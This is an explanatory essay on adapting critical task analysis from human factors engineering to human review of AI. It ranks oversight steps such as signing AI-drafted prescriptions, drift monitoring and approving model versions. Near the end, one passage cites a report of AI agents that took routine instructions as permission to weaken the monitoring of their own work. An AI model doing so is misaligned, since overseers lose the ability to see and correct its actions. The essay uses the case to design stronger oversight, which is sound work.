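# Critical task analysis for human review of AI: finding the checks whose omission would do most harm

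## What makes a task critical, and what human review of AI consists of

Critical task analysis is a method from human factors engineering, the discipline that fits equipment and procedures to the people who use them. Analysts use it to identify which human tasks in a system would cause serious damage if they failed, and to work out how each might fail. US defence engineers have practised some form of it since at least the 1970s, and oil and gas operators, nuclear plants and medical device makers use it now. Human checks on AI are also tasks, such as when a doctor signs a prescription that software drafted or a programmer approves a command that an AI agent proposes to run. Some of these checks matter far more than others, and analysts can use the method to find out which.

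*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that uses software to look for bleeding in the brain on head CT scans. The software highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency doctor reviews the flags, reads the images and decides what to do. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. A clinical safety officer watches for drift, a decline in the model's performance over time. If a pattern of errors emerges, the clinical lead can suspend the tool. If the hospital were short of staff and had to drop one of these checks for a month, which omission would do the most harm?

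Skipping one radiologist's read, the last look before treatment, exposes one patient, but a month without monitoring for drift could expose every patient the tool sees after it starts to go wrong. Which check is most critical also depends on what the hospital counts as bad enough to worry about, and engineers settle that with a definition.

### Four definitions of a critical task

The *Critical Task Analysis Report* (2013), in EverySpec's library of military standards, is a template that US defence contractors use for their reports. It defines a task as critical if it requires human performance and if failure to accomplish it as the system requires "will likely have adverse effects on cost, system reliability, efficiency, effectiveness, or safety".

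The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, uses a higher threshold for harm. Its *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) defines a critical task as a user task which, if done incorrectly or not at all, "would or could cause serious harm to the patient or user". The 2016 edition counts compromised medical care as harm. FDA reissued the guidance in August 2026, and the consultancy Research Collective reports that the new edition defines "harm" and "serious harm" separately.

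The Energy Institute, the professional body of the energy industry, defines a safety critical task in its *Guidance on human factors safety critical task analysis* (2020) as one where human factors could cause or contribute to a major accident, or fail to reduce the effect of one. The term "major accident" comes from British regulations and means a large emission, fire or explosion that seriously endangers people or the environment.

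Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, NOPSEMA, defines critical tasks in *Critical task analysis* (2026) as activities that people are expected to perform as barriers against an incident or its escalation. The definition also covers maintaining physical and technological barriers, so testing an alarm is a critical task, as is responding to it.

These definitions classify some real tasks differently. Two more jobs at the hospital show how. A technician tests each week that the tool's urgent alerts reach the doctor on call, and a clerk checks the billing code that the software drafts. The energy definition refers to a major accident, such as a refinery fire, and a reasonable hospital equivalent is a single fault that harms many patients. The verdicts in the table come from applying each definition's wording to the hospital by analogy and are not rulings by any of the four bodies.

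| Review step | Defence | Medical devices | Energy industry | Offshore regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reads a scan the tool marked normal | Critical | Critical | Doubtful: one miss harms one patient | Critical |
| Senior radiologist audits past diagnoses | Critical | Doubtful: the auditor may not be a user of the device | Critical if the audit is what would expose a spreading fault | Critical |
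| Safety officer watches for drift | Critical | Doubtful, for the same reason | Critical | Critical |
| Technician tests the urgent alerts | Critical | Critical if the alert is part of the device | Critical | Critical, as upkeep of a barrier |
| Clerk checks the billing code | Critical, on grounds of cost | Not critical | Not critical | Not critical |

The radiologist's read is the obvious candidate for a critical task, but it is the step the energy definition is least certain to cover. The energy definition easily covers the drift check, which the medical device definition may miss because FDA is concerned with people who operate or handle the device. An organisation that borrows a definition without noticing what harm it was written to prevent will protect the wrong checks.

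The definitions also differ on how likely the harm must be. The defence definition uses "will likely", while FDA's uses "would or could". The difference is small for a valve that floods a tank whenever an operator leaves it open, but large for a check on software that is usually right. Suppose, with invented figures, that one scan in a thousand contains a bleed that the tool misses and the radiologist would catch. If the radiologist skips one scan, the chance of missing such a bleed is one in a thousand, so harm is not "likely" in any ordinary sense. If the radiologist skips every scan for a year at a hospital that takes 20,000 a year, about twenty patients leave with an undetected bleed. FDA's "could" covers the task in both cases, but the defence wording covers it only if "task" means the ongoing duty of reading scans rather than the reading of a single scan.

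FDA relies more on the severity of possible harm than on its probability to decide which use errors need to be designed out, because the probability of use errors is very hard to determine and many aren't anticipated until people try the device in simulated use. The same reasoning applies fairly well to AI review, at least at first, when there is no record of what a new tool's reviewers miss.

A broad definition also has drawbacks. The Energy Institute warns against treating every task that can injure someone as safety critical, and calls it a common trap to conclude that all procedures are. Analysts then spend their time on steps that have little to do with major accidents. Medical device makers had a more direct reason to resist a broad definition. In December 2022 FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit before marketing a device. Under the draft, a new device with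 any critical task needed a full report with validation testing, which means tests with representative users of the final design. McCarty (2023), in *FDA's human factors draft draws fire for introduction of critical task concept*, reported that industry groups attacked the draft because they expected it to expand the need for human factors studies. FDA had already defined critical tasks in 2016, but the draft made more of the submission requirements depend on that definition.

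FDA's final guidance of May 2026 left the concept of a critical task unchanged but added a decision point. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Submissions*, explains that a manufacturer that finds critical tasks now also considers the history of the user interface, its complexity and the adequacy of existing risk controls before deciding whether to submit test data. Fiala and Maiorana (2026), in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, give the example of a single-use blood lancet with a self-retracting blade. It has critical tasks, but FDA does not expect new test data because the design is simple and similar products have been on the market for years. Lenz doubts that the change will reduce manufacturers' work much, and thinks more devices may end up needing a study.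 Still, it is useful to separate whether a task is critical, which depends on the consequences of failure, from how much evidence to require about it. An organisation can then require less evidence about a task while still classifying it as critical.

For AI review, the defence definition works best without cost and efficiency. Almost any check affects them, so including them would make nearly every check critical and the list would not help set priorities. A critical task is then a human task where failure to do it, or to do it as required, is likely to harm safety or reliability. "Likely" has to apply to the task over its whole time in use, for the reason the scan figures show. Reliability stays in the definition because an AI system that decides loans or benefits can go badly wrong without physically injuring anyone. A review step is a specific human action that checks, approves, corrects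 or stops something an AI system has produced or is about to do.

### What a defence analysis has to record

The idea is older than any of the four texts. A US military specification, *Human Engineering Requirements for Military Systems, Equipment and Facilities* (1979), called for further analysis of tasks that require critical human performance. The U.S. Air Force's *Human Factors Engineering Program for Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Systems* (1986) defined critical tasks in nearly the words that defence contractors use today. As a second criterion, it also counted human performance as critical where the design of the equipment pushed people close to the limits of their abilities and so put the mission, the equipment or its operators at risk. One of its examples was a human reaction time too slow for the system.

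Later definitions dropped that clause, but it is useful for human review of AI. It describes the position of a reviewer who has four seconds to approve each action of a fast software agent. The problem is the pace of the work, and a definition based only on consequences does not draw attention to it.

Once a task is on the critical list, the analyst has to study it in detail. The current US standard, *MIL-STD-46855A*, names 23 things to identify. They include:

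- the information the person needs, including the cues that tell them to start, and separately the information they actually have;
- the decisions they could reach, and the actions that could follow from each;
- the time available;
- the feedback that tells them whether their action was adequate, or that they failed to act;
- the probability and severity of error, and the chance of recovering from it;
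- other tasks that compete for their attention at the same moment.

Under *MIL-STD-46855A*, analysts must cover degraded modes of operation as well as normal ones. The standard applies only when a contract cites it, in whole or in part.

Some of the items concern body movements and workspace, and matter little to someone at a screen. Others fit AI review closely. When the tool has marked a scan normal, for example, the radiologist needs the images, the earlier scans and the reason the doctor ordered this one, but the reading software may show the tool's verdict first and leave the rest two clicks away. The normal mark also cues her to move on, where a flag would cue her to look hard, although only a scan marked normal can contain a bleed that the tool missed. If she wrongly approves the verdict, feedback may arrive days later at another hospital, or never. An analyst can find these gaps by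 filling in the list, without running an experiment, which is much of the reason for having one.

### The operations inside human oversight

All of this is usually called "human oversight", a term people use loosely. Gaube and colleagues define it as deliberate human activity that aims to mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it, and they succeed if they reduce the likelihood and severity of harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) takes a similar view, but distinguishes "meaningful" oversight, in which the person's involvement improves the decisions and is more than a formality, from "effective" oversight, which has a tangible good result, such as preventing harm.

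In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) propose separating "control" from "oversight". Control covers operational measures that act before or during a system's operation and aim to prevent failure. Oversight covers work that comes after the event or belongs to policy and governance. They concede that the boundary can move, because managers can describe a factory line with a human quality inspector either as an automated process under oversight or as one larger system with a control inside it. For a critical task analysis, these labels matter less than their point that oversight can prevent harm only if somebody also has a means of control. For example, a safety officer who sees a model drifting cannot prevent harm without a way to get it switched off.

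An analyst needs something finer than either term. The word "oversight" covers at least six operations, and they fail in different ways.

- Checking a single output: a person compares one product of the system with the evidence and corrects it if it is wrong, as a radiologist does with a drafted report. Each check protects one case.
- Approving an action: an AI agent proposes to send a payment or delete some files and waits for consent. The reviewer has to judge consequences that have not happened yet, and some of them nobody can undo.
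- Watching a running system: a person follows its behaviour without approving each item. The difficulty is to notice the few signs of trouble among many ordinary signals.
- Stopping the system: a person halts it, suspends it or takes over. This needs authority, a mechanism that works and enough time. People may go years without doing it.
- Auditing samples: a person examines a selection of finished cases. That is usually too late for those cases, but it can reveal a pattern that no single case shows.
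- Approving a new version: a person decides whether a changed model or a new set of instructions may go into use. One decision affects every case that follows.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers: a real-time layer that deals with single outputs before harm occurs, a systemic layer that recalibrates, redesigns or retrains, and a compliance layer that enforces rules and contracts. The layers are roles, and one person can hold several. A radiologist who corrects the tool's report and also tells the safety officer that it keeps missing the same kind of bleed is working in both the real-time and systemic layers. If she stops reading carefully, the hospital loses both her corrections and her warnings to the safety officer, even though its organisation chart shows only one of these roles.

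The EDPS regards real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. That is a fair presumption for a benefits office that decides a few dozen claims a day, but it weakens as systems get faster or harder to follow. Manheim and Homewood give the example of code that language models write for complex systems. Tests can catch some faults, but a person watching the changes as they happen often cannot tell what they will do. In such a workflow, the visible approval button may protect rather little, and the step whose omission would do most harm may be approving a new version or setting limits beforehand.

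### Omission, rubber-stamping, bias and complacency

An omission occurs when nobody performs a review step. It may be visible in the log, as when the night shift has no second reader and the log shows none, or hidden, as when someone records the step as done without really checking. Both count as omissions because an error passes through either way, but the false record is worse in one respect, because colleagues at later steps believe that somebody checked.

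Rubber-stamping is approving an output without examining it well enough to notice a serious error. The reviewer may open the case and scroll through it before clicking to approve. At the extreme, the reviewer skips the check entirely but still records an approval. The EDPS uses the term "quasi-automation" for a related condition, in which a person formally decides but in practice follows the system. Its example is a tool that the police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation but often went with the rating. Frequent agreement alone doesn't show that they were rubber-stamping, since a good tool deserves frequent agreement, so one would also need to know whether they would have caught a bad rating.

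Some rubber-stamping results from how a system is designed. Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include a person only to meet a formal requirement, with no provision for that person's own judgement. Reviewers may also see a problem and approve anyway because they fear the consequences of wrongly overruling the system.

Automation bias is relying on automated advice instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Even a reviewer who studies a case at length can let the software's suggestion shape how she interprets it, and experiments have found the effect in experienced radiologists as well as beginners. Automation complacency is monitoring a system too little because it usually works. The two often occur together, but they call for different remedies. Having a reviewer record her own opinion before she sees the software's may help if she tends to give the advice too much weight,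 but it does little if she isn't paying attention to the case.

### A new use for an old method

Applying critical task analysis to the human review of AI is new. Its definitions and defence checklist are well established for missiles, refineries and infusion pumps, with decades of industrial practice behind them. We can only infer by analogy that they will identify the right checks on an AI system, since in both settings a person can stop a fault from causing harm.

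Critical task analysis already reaches some AI products by two routes. Defence contracts that cite *MIL-STD-46855A* apply it to the whole system, including software and user interfaces. AI tools that count as medical devices fall under FDA's human factors guidance, which is not legally binding. One of Fiala and Maiorana's cases shows the limits of this second route. A company that sells software for detecting gastrointestinal lesions changes the detection algorithm but not the screen, users or labelling. This change falls into the guidance's lowest category, so the company need only submit a short summary with a statement that the change does not affect human factors.

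That is sensible for a conventional device, since the buttons have not moved, but an updated AI model can change the reviewer's task without changing the interface. Suppose the new algorithm finds more lesions overall but has begun to miss a flat kind that the old one caught. The doctor now has different errors to catch, and she cannot tell this from her screen, which looks the same as before. FDA treats the list of critical tasks as subject to change while a design evolves. Analysts of AI review would have to reopen the list whenever the model changes, even if the interface does not.

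The closest published work appears to be the framework by Gaube and colleagues, which came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields. It includes a template for recording who oversees what, which signals they receive, what authority they have and how they intervene. The researchers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the job to the other. The template also has an entry for the risks of each oversight task, such as unclear lines of escalation. Critical task analysis would add a ranking of the checks by how much harm would result from missing each one, which the template doesn't include.

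## Listing every review step in a workflow

An organisation has to list its checks before it can rank them. Human factors analysts usually draw up the list with hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a task into goals, sub-goals and single operations, with plans that give the order of the work. The method dates from the 1960s, when researchers needed a way to train operators for steel and petrochemical plants. Time-and-motion study, the established technique, suited repetitive manual jobs but gave little help with jobs that consist mostly of watching and deciding, as reviewing AI output does.

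### From a goal down to single operations

In *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, Annett (2003), one of the method's originators, starts with the goal of a task rather than a list of activities, because people often reach the same goal by different routes. He uses "goal" to mean a state of affairs that somebody can verify. "The prescription contains no serious error" would qualify, but "the doctor signs the prescription" would not, since a doctor can sign a prescription that poisons the patient.

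NOPSEMA sets out the procedure in six steps. The analyst:

1. chooses the task and the purpose of the analysis;
2. collects information from observation, interviews and documents;
3. writes the overall goal at the top of the page;
4. splits it into sub-goals that together add up to the goal;
5. splits each sub-goal further until only operations remain, each of them a verb with an object;
6. adds plans that say in what order, and under what conditions, people do the parts.

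In the regulator's worked example, the six-monthly service of a crane has seven sub-goals. One is to inspect the bearing on which the crane turns. That inspection includes sampling the grease, which involves operations such as filling and labelling a container.

A plan may set a fixed sequence, let people do the parts in any order or at the same time, have them repeat parts until some condition holds, or branch. Branches deserve the closest reading in AI review, because a branch can remove a check from most cases while the check still appears in the procedure. One example is "If the tool's confidence is above 95 per cent, release the output." Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues (2024), in *What kinds of insights do Safety-I and Safety-II approaches provide?*, mapped how a 54-bed surgical emergency unit in England looks after patients who may be getting worse. Their top-level plan branches on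 a score based on the patient's vital signs. If the score is normal, care goes on as before. Only a raised score brings in a senior nurse or a doctor, so a patient whose score is wrongly normal misses the doctor's assessment.

In Annett's scheme, an operation has a goal, an input that starts it, an action, and feedback showing that the goal has been reached. He thinks people commonly underestimate feedback problems, perhaps because they describe tasks as things to do rather than states to achieve. Lack of feedback is a serious problem in AI review. When a doctor signs an AI-drafted prescription, the screen confirms her signature, but nothing confirms that she read the draft well enough to find an error.

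### The same analysis as a table

A tree diagram shows the structure of a task clearly, but a table is easier to use for detailed work. The analyst copies each bottom-level operation into the left-hand column and chooses the other columns to suit the purpose. Ashour, Phipps and Ashcroft (2022) built such a table in *Predicting dispensing errors in community pharmacies*, drawing on 12 hours of observation at three pharmacies in England and focus groups with seven pharmacists.

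Ashour and colleagues broke the pharmacist's final check, which a manager might list as one item, into more than a dozen operations. In some, the pharmacist checks the medicine's name, strength and quantity against the prescription. In others, she checks the prescription against the patient, looking for interactions between medicines or a dose that is wrong for the patient's age. A pharmacist who does only the first kind can hand over exactly what the doctor ordered and still harm the patient. Annett has a rule that exposes such gaps: the operations under a goal should cover it completely without overlapping. If the goal can fail even when people do every listed operation correctly, the list is incomplete.

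The pharmacy table also has a column for recovery, meaning a later step where someone could still catch the error. In the published extract, which covers the final check, the pharmacists named such a step for only one operation, confirming that all the prescriptions in a basket belong to the same patient. Across the whole dispensing task they identified 88 possible errors, and the largest group, with 19 entries, was omitted checks. Experienced pharmacists thought these errors could happen, but nobody counted how often they do.

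### Adding the AI to the list

Ashour and colleagues used SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, which came out of the nuclear industry in the 1980s. An analyst first does a hierarchical task analysis, then checks the operations against a standard list of error types. In Human Reliability Associates' *AI Agents and Human Performance*, the human factors consultant Dominic Furniss extends the method to work that people share with AI. Annett had already allowed for operations done by a machine. At this stage, Furniss adds the step of recording whether a person or an AI does each operation and what information passes between them.

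His example begins with three conventional steps: an operator checks a reading, the operator adjusts a valve, and a supervisor approves the change. With an AI system in place there are seven:

1. The AI monitors the reading all the time.
2. The AI alerts the operator when the reading deviates.
3. The operator reviews what the AI recommends.
4. The operator confirms the action or overrides it.
5. The AI makes the adjustment.
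6. The operator monitors the result.
7. The supervisor reviews the AI's log and approves.

Summarizing this list as "operator oversight" would be accurate but would hide most of the problems with the arrangement. A person used to read the gauge, but now nobody has to look at it until the AI raises an alert. If the AI misses a deviation, the operator's review never starts. The supervisor approves an adjustment after the AI has moved the valve, so her review may improve the next adjustment but can't prevent this one. She also works from the AI's log, so if the AI misread the gauge, she sees the same wrong reading and has nothing to compare it with.

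*A Conceptual Framework for Human-AI Collaborative Genome Annotation* (2025) applies hierarchical task analysis to the labelling of genes, assigning some operations to the AI and others to people. It notes that in some settings these responsibilities shift as needs change. When they do, an analyst has to write a condition in the "who" column, such as "the pharmacist if the patient takes more than ten medicines, otherwise nobody".

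Furniss's extension is a proposal from a consultancy that sells this kind of analysis, and he reports no trial of it on a working AI system. This hardly matters for the mapping itself, which is simple, but it is not known whether analysts who use the full method find more of the important failures.

### What people actually do

Copying the official procedure is the quickest way to fill in the table, but it can produce a wrong list. Furniss and Mark Sujan mapped the work of an intensive care unit to see where automation might fit. They learned that nurses sometimes broke hospital rules by giving a drug before any doctor had prescribed it, when the patient needed it urgently and no doctor was available. Nurses saw less risk in this if the drug was mild, the patient was already receiving it, or the nurse was experienced.

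*Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* (Furniss, Nelson and colleagues, 2020) describes what appears to be the same project, on a 20-bed unit in the English Midlands. When an infusion was about to run out and the doctors were busy, a nurse might continue it and obtain the order later. The unit also required a second nurse to check each infusion before it started. In practice, nurses sometimes skipped this check or did it after the drug was already running, and often the two nurses did it together, which made it less independent. The check was recorded as two signatures on paper, so an analyst who had only the paper could not have told these cases apart. The evidence comes from workshops with the unit's clinicians, so it establishes that these practices existed but not how common they were.

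Suppose a hospital had designed an AI prescribing system around its written rules. The system might have refused to release a drug without a prescription, forcing the nurse to delay urgent treatment or work around the software. The project team thought of a better design, in which the nurse records that she is giving an unprescribed drug and the system immediately flags it for a doctor to review. The nurses said nobody could build this, because managers would clamp down on giving unprescribed drugs if they learned of it. They were uneasy about telling management at all.

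The Energy Institute therefore advises analysts to agree on confidentiality beforehand and to have managers promise no repercussions. It recommends combining documents and interviews with observation. Having someone walk through the task and explain each action works well because it avoids interrupting real work at a bad moment. For *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, a researcher observed intensive care clinicians over 30 morning shifts of eight and a half hours each, and the team identified six core tasks from those observations. Observing only morning shifts might still miss a workaround that staff use at night, when fewer doctors are around.

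People also don't always know what they rely on. Annett recalls a case in which skilled operators could not say which cues they used for an important decision. An experiment that blocked one source of information at a time showed that they went by the sound of the machinery, although one would expect them to go by the look of the product. The same method would work for reviewers of AI output. If hiding the laboratory results doesn't change which drafts a doctor rejects, she isn't using them, even if she says in the interview that she is.

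Recording every departure from procedure as an error can also mislead. Sujan and colleagues studied their surgical unit twice, once with SHERPA and once with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which is used to study how and why everyday work varies. In the SHERPA table, a late set of vital signs is a failure. The FRAM study found that a nurse might be late because the patient was asleep or because someone sicker needed her. FRAM took 31 interviews and 14 workshops, while the SHERPA analysis needed four clinicians, so few organisations will want to do both for every workflow. A less laborious compromise is to note the reason for each departure in the task table before deciding whether it is a fault.

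### How much detail to include

The Energy Institute has found that people often describe a critical task at the wrong level. "Draining operation" is too wide, because it doesn't specify what is being drained and different vessels need different steps, while "open valve" is too narrow. When a gas main leaks, some companies name the critical task as "clamp main", the last step before an incident would occur. But by then the crew has located the leak, estimated how much gas is escaping, and decided whether to work in the same trench as the gas. The Energy Institute would call the task "repair gas escape" and analyse all of these steps.

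Like "draining operation", "human in the loop" is too broad to analyse because it does not say who does what to which output. "The doctor clicks approve" is too narrow, like "clamp main". Whether the review goes well mostly depends on what happens before the click, when the doctor opens the record, finds the current list of medicines and compares the draft with it. An analyst who looked only at the click would focus on people hitting the wrong button and miss mistakes in these earlier steps.

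Annett's rule is to stop splitting an operation when the probability that it fails, multiplied by the severity of the failure, is acceptably low. The analyst may have to guess both numbers. The resulting table will be uneven, as it should be, because comparing drugs and doses may need ten lines while printing the list needs one. Sujan and colleagues at first broke the recording of vital signs down to the software that nurses used, then went back to a single step because the extra detail was not useful. For AI review, it also seems sensible, as a rule of thumb, to split a check wherever two parts of it use different information or someone could skip one part and still do the other.

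The Energy Institute regards supervision as important but hard to analyse, and it counts audit, inspection and the management of change as support activities that analysts wrongly list as safety critical tasks. Some practitioners complain that these activities divert effort from the front line. The remedy for supervision is to name a specific action on specific equipment with a clear link to the hazard, such as a supervisor checking that a section of pipe is properly shut off. Audit can be made specific in the same way, so that "audit the AI" becomes "each month the medication safety pharmacist compares 50 signed prescriptions with the patients' records". An analyst can work with this task because someone could forget it, do only half of it or use the wrong records.

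The Energy Institute would still leave activities such as management of change until the front-line tasks are done. That order makes sense in a refinery, where a change-control form is far removed from the operation of a valve. It makes much less sense for AI, where approving a new model version counts as management of change but affects every later case, so that approval belongs on the list from the start.

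### Two more columns for AI review

None of the tables described so far has a column for what happens by default when a person skips a step. A valve that nobody touches stays where it is, but with software, the designer or the customer has chosen what happens to an unreviewed output. The three main possibilities are that it goes ahead as if approved, it waits until someone acts, or the system blocks it and somebody has to start again.

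The harm from an omitted review depends heavily on whether the unreviewed prescription goes ahead or waits. If it goes ahead, any error in it reaches the next person or the patient. If it waits, an error does no harm for now, but all the correct prescriptions wait too, and a patient may go home without insulin. The intensive care nurses broke the rules because waiting was sometimes more dangerous. They thought it was impossible to design a system that lets the drug go ahead at once and requires a review straight afterwards.

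A safe default also works only against omissions that the system can detect. The software would hold an unsigned prescription, but if a doctor signs without reading, it lets the prescription through. Reading and signing therefore need separate rows in the table, because the default may be "waits" for a missing signature but is "goes ahead" for a missing read.

The other column is for errors that only this reviewer has the information to catch. If three people could spot a wrong dose, two chances to catch it remain after one of them skips the check, but if only the person who skipped it could spot the error, none remain. SHERPA's recovery column is similar, but it records whether a later step could catch the error. For AI review, the analyst also wants to know whether an earlier step could catch it, and why a particular person could. To fill in the column, the analyst works out which document,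 observation or memory would reveal each kind of error, and who has access to it at the time of the check.

The entry for a review step can become false without any visible change to the workflow. Suppose a hospital moves the signing of prescriptions from the ward doctor to a colleague in another building who has never met the patient. A doctor still signs at the same point in the procedure, but the review no longer includes whatever only the ward doctor knew.

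### The table for a worked example

A hypothetical hospital uses an AI system to draft 10,000 discharge prescriptions a year. A doctor signs each one, a pharmacist reviews it, and a nurse goes through the list with the patient. Of these drafts, 200 contain a serious dose error or a serious drug interaction, and all three reviewers have the information to catch it. Another 20 restart a drug that the doctor stopped on purpose during the stay. The doctor didn't record the decision or tell the patient, so the drug looks to everyone else like one of the patient's regular medicines. The other 9,780 have no serious error.

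The overall goal is for the patient to go home with a correct list of medicines and understand it. For each patient, staff and software work through parts 1 to 4 in order, while part 5 runs alongside on its own timetable. In part 2, each time the doctor finds an error, she corrects the draft and compares it again before she signs.

| No. | Who | Operation | Information available | If skipped | Serious errors only they can catch |
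|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Doctor | Records each drug stopped during the stay | Own decision | Goes ahead: the AI may restart the drug | Not a review step |
| 1.2 | AI | Drafts the prescription | Medicines record, test results | Waits: a doctor writes it by hand | Not a review step |
| 2.1 | Doctor | Compares each drug and dose with the patient's treatment | Draft, record, memory of the stay | Goes ahead if the doctor signs anyway | Drugs stopped on purpose: 20 a year |
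| 2.2 | Doctor | Signs the prescription | Draft | Waits | None |
| 3.1 | Pharmacist | Checks doses and interactions against the patient's record | Signed prescription, record | Goes ahead if the pharmacist releases it anyway | None of the 220 |
| 3.2 | Pharmacist | Releases the prescription | Signed prescription | Waits | None |
| 4.1 | Nurse | Goes through each medicine with the patient | Printed list, record, the patient's answers | Goes ahead: the patient leaves | None of the 220 |
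| 5.1 | Medication safety pharmacist | Compares 50 finished prescriptions a month with the records | Many patients' records at once | Goes ahead: the tool stays in use | Patterns too faint to notice in single cases |
| 5.2 | Chief pharmacist | Approves a new version of the model | Test results, the supplier's list of changes | Waits, or goes ahead if the supplier installs updates itself | New faults, before any patient meets them |
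| 5.3 | Clinical lead | Suspends the tool | Incident reports, audit results | Goes ahead: the tool keeps drafting | None: acts on what others find |

A step with "None" in the last column can still be important. The pharmacist and the nurse have no information about the 200 dose and interaction errors that only they have, but they are two further chances to catch them. A reviewer who has the information may not use it, so calculating what each step is worth requires a separate figure for how often the reviewer at that step misses an error.

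The 20 restarted drugs are one draft in 500. If 20 doctors share the signing equally, each sees such an error about once a year, and in this hospital nobody later in the workflow can catch one the doctor misses. Better record-keeping could change that. *A comprehensive method for the quantification of medication error probability* includes a table of 31 sub-tasks for an emergency department in Hamadan, Iran. In one of them, a nurse crosses out any drug the patient no longer needs in red pen and writes "D.C" beside it. If the invented hospital marked stopped drugs in a similar way at operation 1.1, and the AI and the staff could all see the mark, the AI would be less likely to restart the drug, and the pharmacist and nurse could catch the error if it did. The table comes from an interview with one experienced nurse, so it is good evidence that a hospital can treat this as a separate step,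 but weaker evidence that everyone does it on a busy night.

For operation 5.2, the analyst has to read the supplier's contract to find out whether the supplier installs new versions without asking. If so, the hospital has no approval step to skip, and the chief pharmacist may not know that the tool has changed. Delaying an update is not always safe, though, since the update may repair a known fault.

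## Screening review steps by the harm their failure could cause

The invented hospital's table lists eight review steps. Studying all of them in depth would take about eight working weeks at the rate reported in Risktec's *The human factor*, a consultancy's account of work for an oil and gas operator. Analysts spent about six days screening the operator's tasks, then about five days on each of the three they studied in detail. A hospital may also have a dozen AI tools. Screening is a quick first pass to find the steps that deserve detailed study.

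### The eight-step process

The Energy Institute puts screening near the start of its process for analysing safety critical tasks. The analyst:

1. identifies the main hazards of the site;
2. identifies the safety critical tasks and puts them in order of priority;
3. finds out how people do those tasks;
4. sets the tasks out as lists, diagrams or tables;
5. identifies how people could fail at the important parts, and the performance influencing factors, which are conditions such as time pressure that make failure more or less likely;
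6. chooses measures to control the risk;
7. puts the measures in place and monitors whether they work;
8. reviews how well the process itself went.

A refinery can screen its tasks before breaking them down because it already has a list of them, with entries such as "load a road tanker". Checks on AI output are often hidden inside other jobs, so the analyst needs at least a rough task table before screening. The screening tools also work on the parts of a task, which is how some practitioners use them and how the hospital would.

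### Consequence against human involvement

The simplest tool is a matrix with two scales. The analyst grades each task on both, and the combination gives it a high, medium or low priority.

| Grade | Consequence of human failure | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| High | Could lead directly to a major accident | Extensive or complex interaction with safety critical equipment or processes |
| Medium | Could escalate to a major accident if other barriers are at risk of failing | Limited or simple interaction |
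| Low | Should not lead to a major accident, directly or indirectly | Minimal interaction |

The consequence scale carries over well if the hospital replaces "major accident" with "serious harm to a patient", but the same step can get two grades, depending on the error in the draft. Suppose the doctor doesn't compare the draft with the patient's treatment. The pharmacist and the nurse could still catch a wrong dose, which suggests a grade of medium. But the grade is high if the draft restarts a drug she had stopped on purpose, because nobody after her can catch that error.

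The involvement scale is less suitable. It makes sense in a refinery, where a job with more valves to turn gives people more chances to turn the wrong one. But approving a new version of an AI model may take a single click, which counts as minimal interaction even though it affects every later patient. A British oil and gas terminal rewrote the scale to measure the demands on the person instead. A high grade then means a heavy mental load, a lot to remember, several activities at once or frequent interruptions at critical moments, which describes a doctor signing prescriptions on a busy ward rather well. However, someone who watches a reliable system all day would still get a low grade on the rewritten scale, although complacency is most likely in that job.

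Some organisations rank tasks by consequence alone. This seems the safer choice for AI review until an organisation has evidence about which checks its staff find hard.

### Five questions, and what they become for AI

The matrix has only a few grades, so many tasks on a large site get the same grade. For such sites the Energy Institute suggests a five-question scheme from *Human factors assessment of safety critical tasks* (1999), which Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published as report OTO 1999/092. In the Energy Institute's example of an adapted question, the answer scores from 0 to 3. The analyst adds up the five scores to get a criticality rating, as Henderson explains in *Task identification for Human Factors Safety Critical Task Analysis*.

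The middle column below adapts the questions to AI review. The adaptation is an analogy and has no record of use behind it.

| Original question | Adaptation for AI review | A step that would score high |
|---|---|---|
| How hazardous is the system? | How hazardous is the decision? | Checking an insulin dose |
| How far does the task introduce ignition sources? | Can the output act directly on the world? | Approving an agent's bank transfer |
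| How far does the task change the operating configuration? | Does the step change a configuration? | Approving a new model version |
| How much damage could incorrect performance cause? | How much damage could a wrong output do? | Checking a dosing rule for all children |
| How far does the task involve defeating protection devices? | Does the step weaken a safeguard? | Agreeing to mute a drug interaction alert |

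A chemical manufacturer has already changed one of the questions. It had no hydrocarbons on site, so instead of asking about ignition, it asked how far the operator directly handles materials that could harm the environment. Moving large quantities scored 2 if they stayed inside vessels or pipework and 3 if they did not. The Energy Institute recommends testing new questions before relying on them.

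The second question needs the most adapting to fit AI review. A wrong AI output may do little harm until something acts on it, just as a gas leak may do little harm until it meets a spark. If an agent runs a bad command in a test copy of a database, the error is contained, like a chemical inside a vessel, but running the same command in the live database is like a spill.

The first and fourth questions look similar but can have different answers. Discharge prescribing is hazardous, so every step in it scores high on the first question. Printing the medicines list is one of those steps, but forgetting to do it causes a short delay, so it scores low on the fourth.

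The fifth question matters more for agents than for tools that only draft text. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports OpenAI's account of agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their work. An analyst who scores only the instruction a person approved would miss this risk, so the score has to cover whatever the agent can do while carrying out the instruction.

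### Scoring the prescription example

Suppose the hospital scores each review step by what could happen if somebody skips it or does it badly, using these scales:

- Hazard of the decision: from 0 for no harm to 3 for death or lasting injury.
- Direct action: 0 if the output waits for the step, 1 if at least two human checks still stand between the output and the patient, 2 if one does, and 3 if none does.
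- Configuration: 0 for no change, 1 for a change that affects one patient, 2 for one ward, and 3 for every patient.
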